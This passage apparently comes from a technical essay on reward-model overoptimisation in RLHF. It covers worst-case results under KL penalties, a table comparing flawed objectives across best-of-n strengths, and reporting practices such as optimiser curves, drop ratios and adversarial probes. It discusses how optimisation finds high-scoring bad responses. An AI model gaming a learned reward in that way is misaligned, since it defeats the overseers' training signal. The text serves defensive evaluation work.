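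A KL penalty does not remove the problem either. Suppose the starting model writes a bad response once in a billion times, and the reward model correctly gives every other response a score of 0. The bad response has a true score of −1 but a learned score of 0.1 × ln(10⁹), or about 2.1. With a penalty weight of β = 0.1, the ideal policy writes it half the time, even though the reward model's average error on the starting model's responses is only about three billionths. Fluri and colleagues prove a general version for reward models trained on preferences, which holds if every prompt has at least one bad response that the starting model is sufficiently unlikely to write. They expect real language models to meet this condition.

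All these negative results concern the worst case. A data distribution counts as unsafe if even one bad reward model has a low average error on it, however unlikely training is to produce that model. Fluri and colleagues say that deep learning often does better than the worst case, and they leave open how far their results explain failures in practice. Search found gibberish that a leading reward model scored highly, which suggests that training leaves large errors on rare responses, although an ordinary chatbot would be very unlikely to produce those particular responses.

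For unregularised optimisation, Fluri and colleagues also found an exact test of whether a distribution is safe, which is a set of linear inequalities. But an engineer needs the true reward to write them down, and could optimise that reward directly if they had it.

The positive result is still good evidence against the strong form of the claim. It gives a condition on the data and the average error that protects against even a perfect optimiser, and a weaker optimiser adds only its own search error to the loss. It is impractical because it covers all optimisers at once. If an engineer commits to best-of-100 and the average error is 0.001, the density-ratio bound limits the expected error at the selected response to at most 0.1. A test can measure an average error of 0.001, so the guarantee becomes practical once the engineer names the optimiser.

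### Reporting results by optimiser

A practical report would therefore give both a reward model's accuracy and its results under named optimisers. The table shows the difference these results make for the two artificial objectives from earlier, one with rare flaws and one with large but independent, normally distributed errors.

| Measure | Rare flaws | Independent normal errors |
|---|---|---|
| Pairwise accuracy | 99.98% | 67% |
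| EPIC distance | 0.035 | 0.50 |
| Normalised drop ratio, best-of-10 | 1.00 | 0.50 |
| Normalised drop ratio, best-of-100 | 0.98 | 0.50 |
| Normalised drop ratio, best-of-1,000 | 0.81 | 0.50 |
| Normalised drop ratio, best-of-10,000 | −0.26 | 0.50 |
| Normalised drop ratio, best-of-100,000 | −1.00 | 0.50 |

The objective with rare flaws scores much better on both optimiser-free measures. This ranking is correct for up to 1,000 draws but wrong for 10,000 or more.

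The report should describe the optimiser in enough detail for readers to judge which outputs it could find. For best-of-n, this means the base model, the number of draws and the longest response allowed. For policy optimisation, it also means the algorithm, the number of updates and the KL penalty. For a search over token sequences, the report should say whether the search had to produce fluent text. These details are easy to publish, but they don't show how the reward model would perform under any other optimiser, so someone who later removes the KL penalty or switches to a different base model has to test again.

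One result at a single search strength can be misleading, so the report should plot learned and gold scores as the search gets stronger. Wen and colleagues' curves for best-of-n showed the difference between combinations where the gold score levelled off and those where it fell, which accuracy had not revealed. Such curves are cheap for best-of-n, because one pool of N scored responses is enough for every n up to N. If we rank the pool from the lowest learned score to the highest, the response in position i wins a random draw of n with probability

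C(i − 1, n − 1) / C(N, n)

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things from a. Weighting the gold scores by these probabilities gives an unbiased estimate of the average result.

For policy optimisation, engineers can score saved versions of the policy at regular intervals. In either case, the curve doesn't cover search beyond its last point. The flawed objective in the table looks almost perfect up to 100 draws, and a pool of 100 responses would usually contain no flaw. The right-hand end of a best-of-n curve is also the least reliable, because it depends on the few highest-scoring responses in each pool.

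Engineers can separate the reward model's faults from the optimiser's by running the same optimiser with the same settings on a gold objective. Suppose that a policy starts with a gold score of 0.20 and reaches only 0.28 when trained on the learned reward. The normalised drop ratio divides this gain by the gain from training on the gold objective. If gold training reaches 0.30, the ratio is 0.8 and most of the problem is weak optimisation. If it reaches 1.00, the ratio is 0.1 and the learned reward is the main fault. Luo and colleagues used the simulator's record in this way to show that the learned reward had caused the wrong-drawer failures.

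This control requires a gold objective, and the ratio can't reveal errors that the gold objective shares with the learned one. The ratio is also unstable when training on the gold model brings little improvement, because its denominator is close to zero. It can also exceed 1. In Razin and colleagues' experiments, some learned rewards at first improved the policy faster than the gold model did, so the ratio can depend on when training stops.

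Finally, the report should include an adversarial probe, a deliberate search for bad responses with high scores. Ordinary optimisation may miss many of these, as it did in Bukharin and colleagues' experiments. A probe should combine several searches, as AutoAttack does for image classifiers, and people should check at least a sample of the results, because a model used as a judge may also rate bad responses highly.

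A successful probe proves that an error exists, but not that normal training would find it. If the probe finds nothing, that shows only that these searches failed with the computing power they had. The report should therefore state how much computing power was available, and engineers have to repeat the probe whenever they retrain the reward model or adopt an optimiser that can search more widely.
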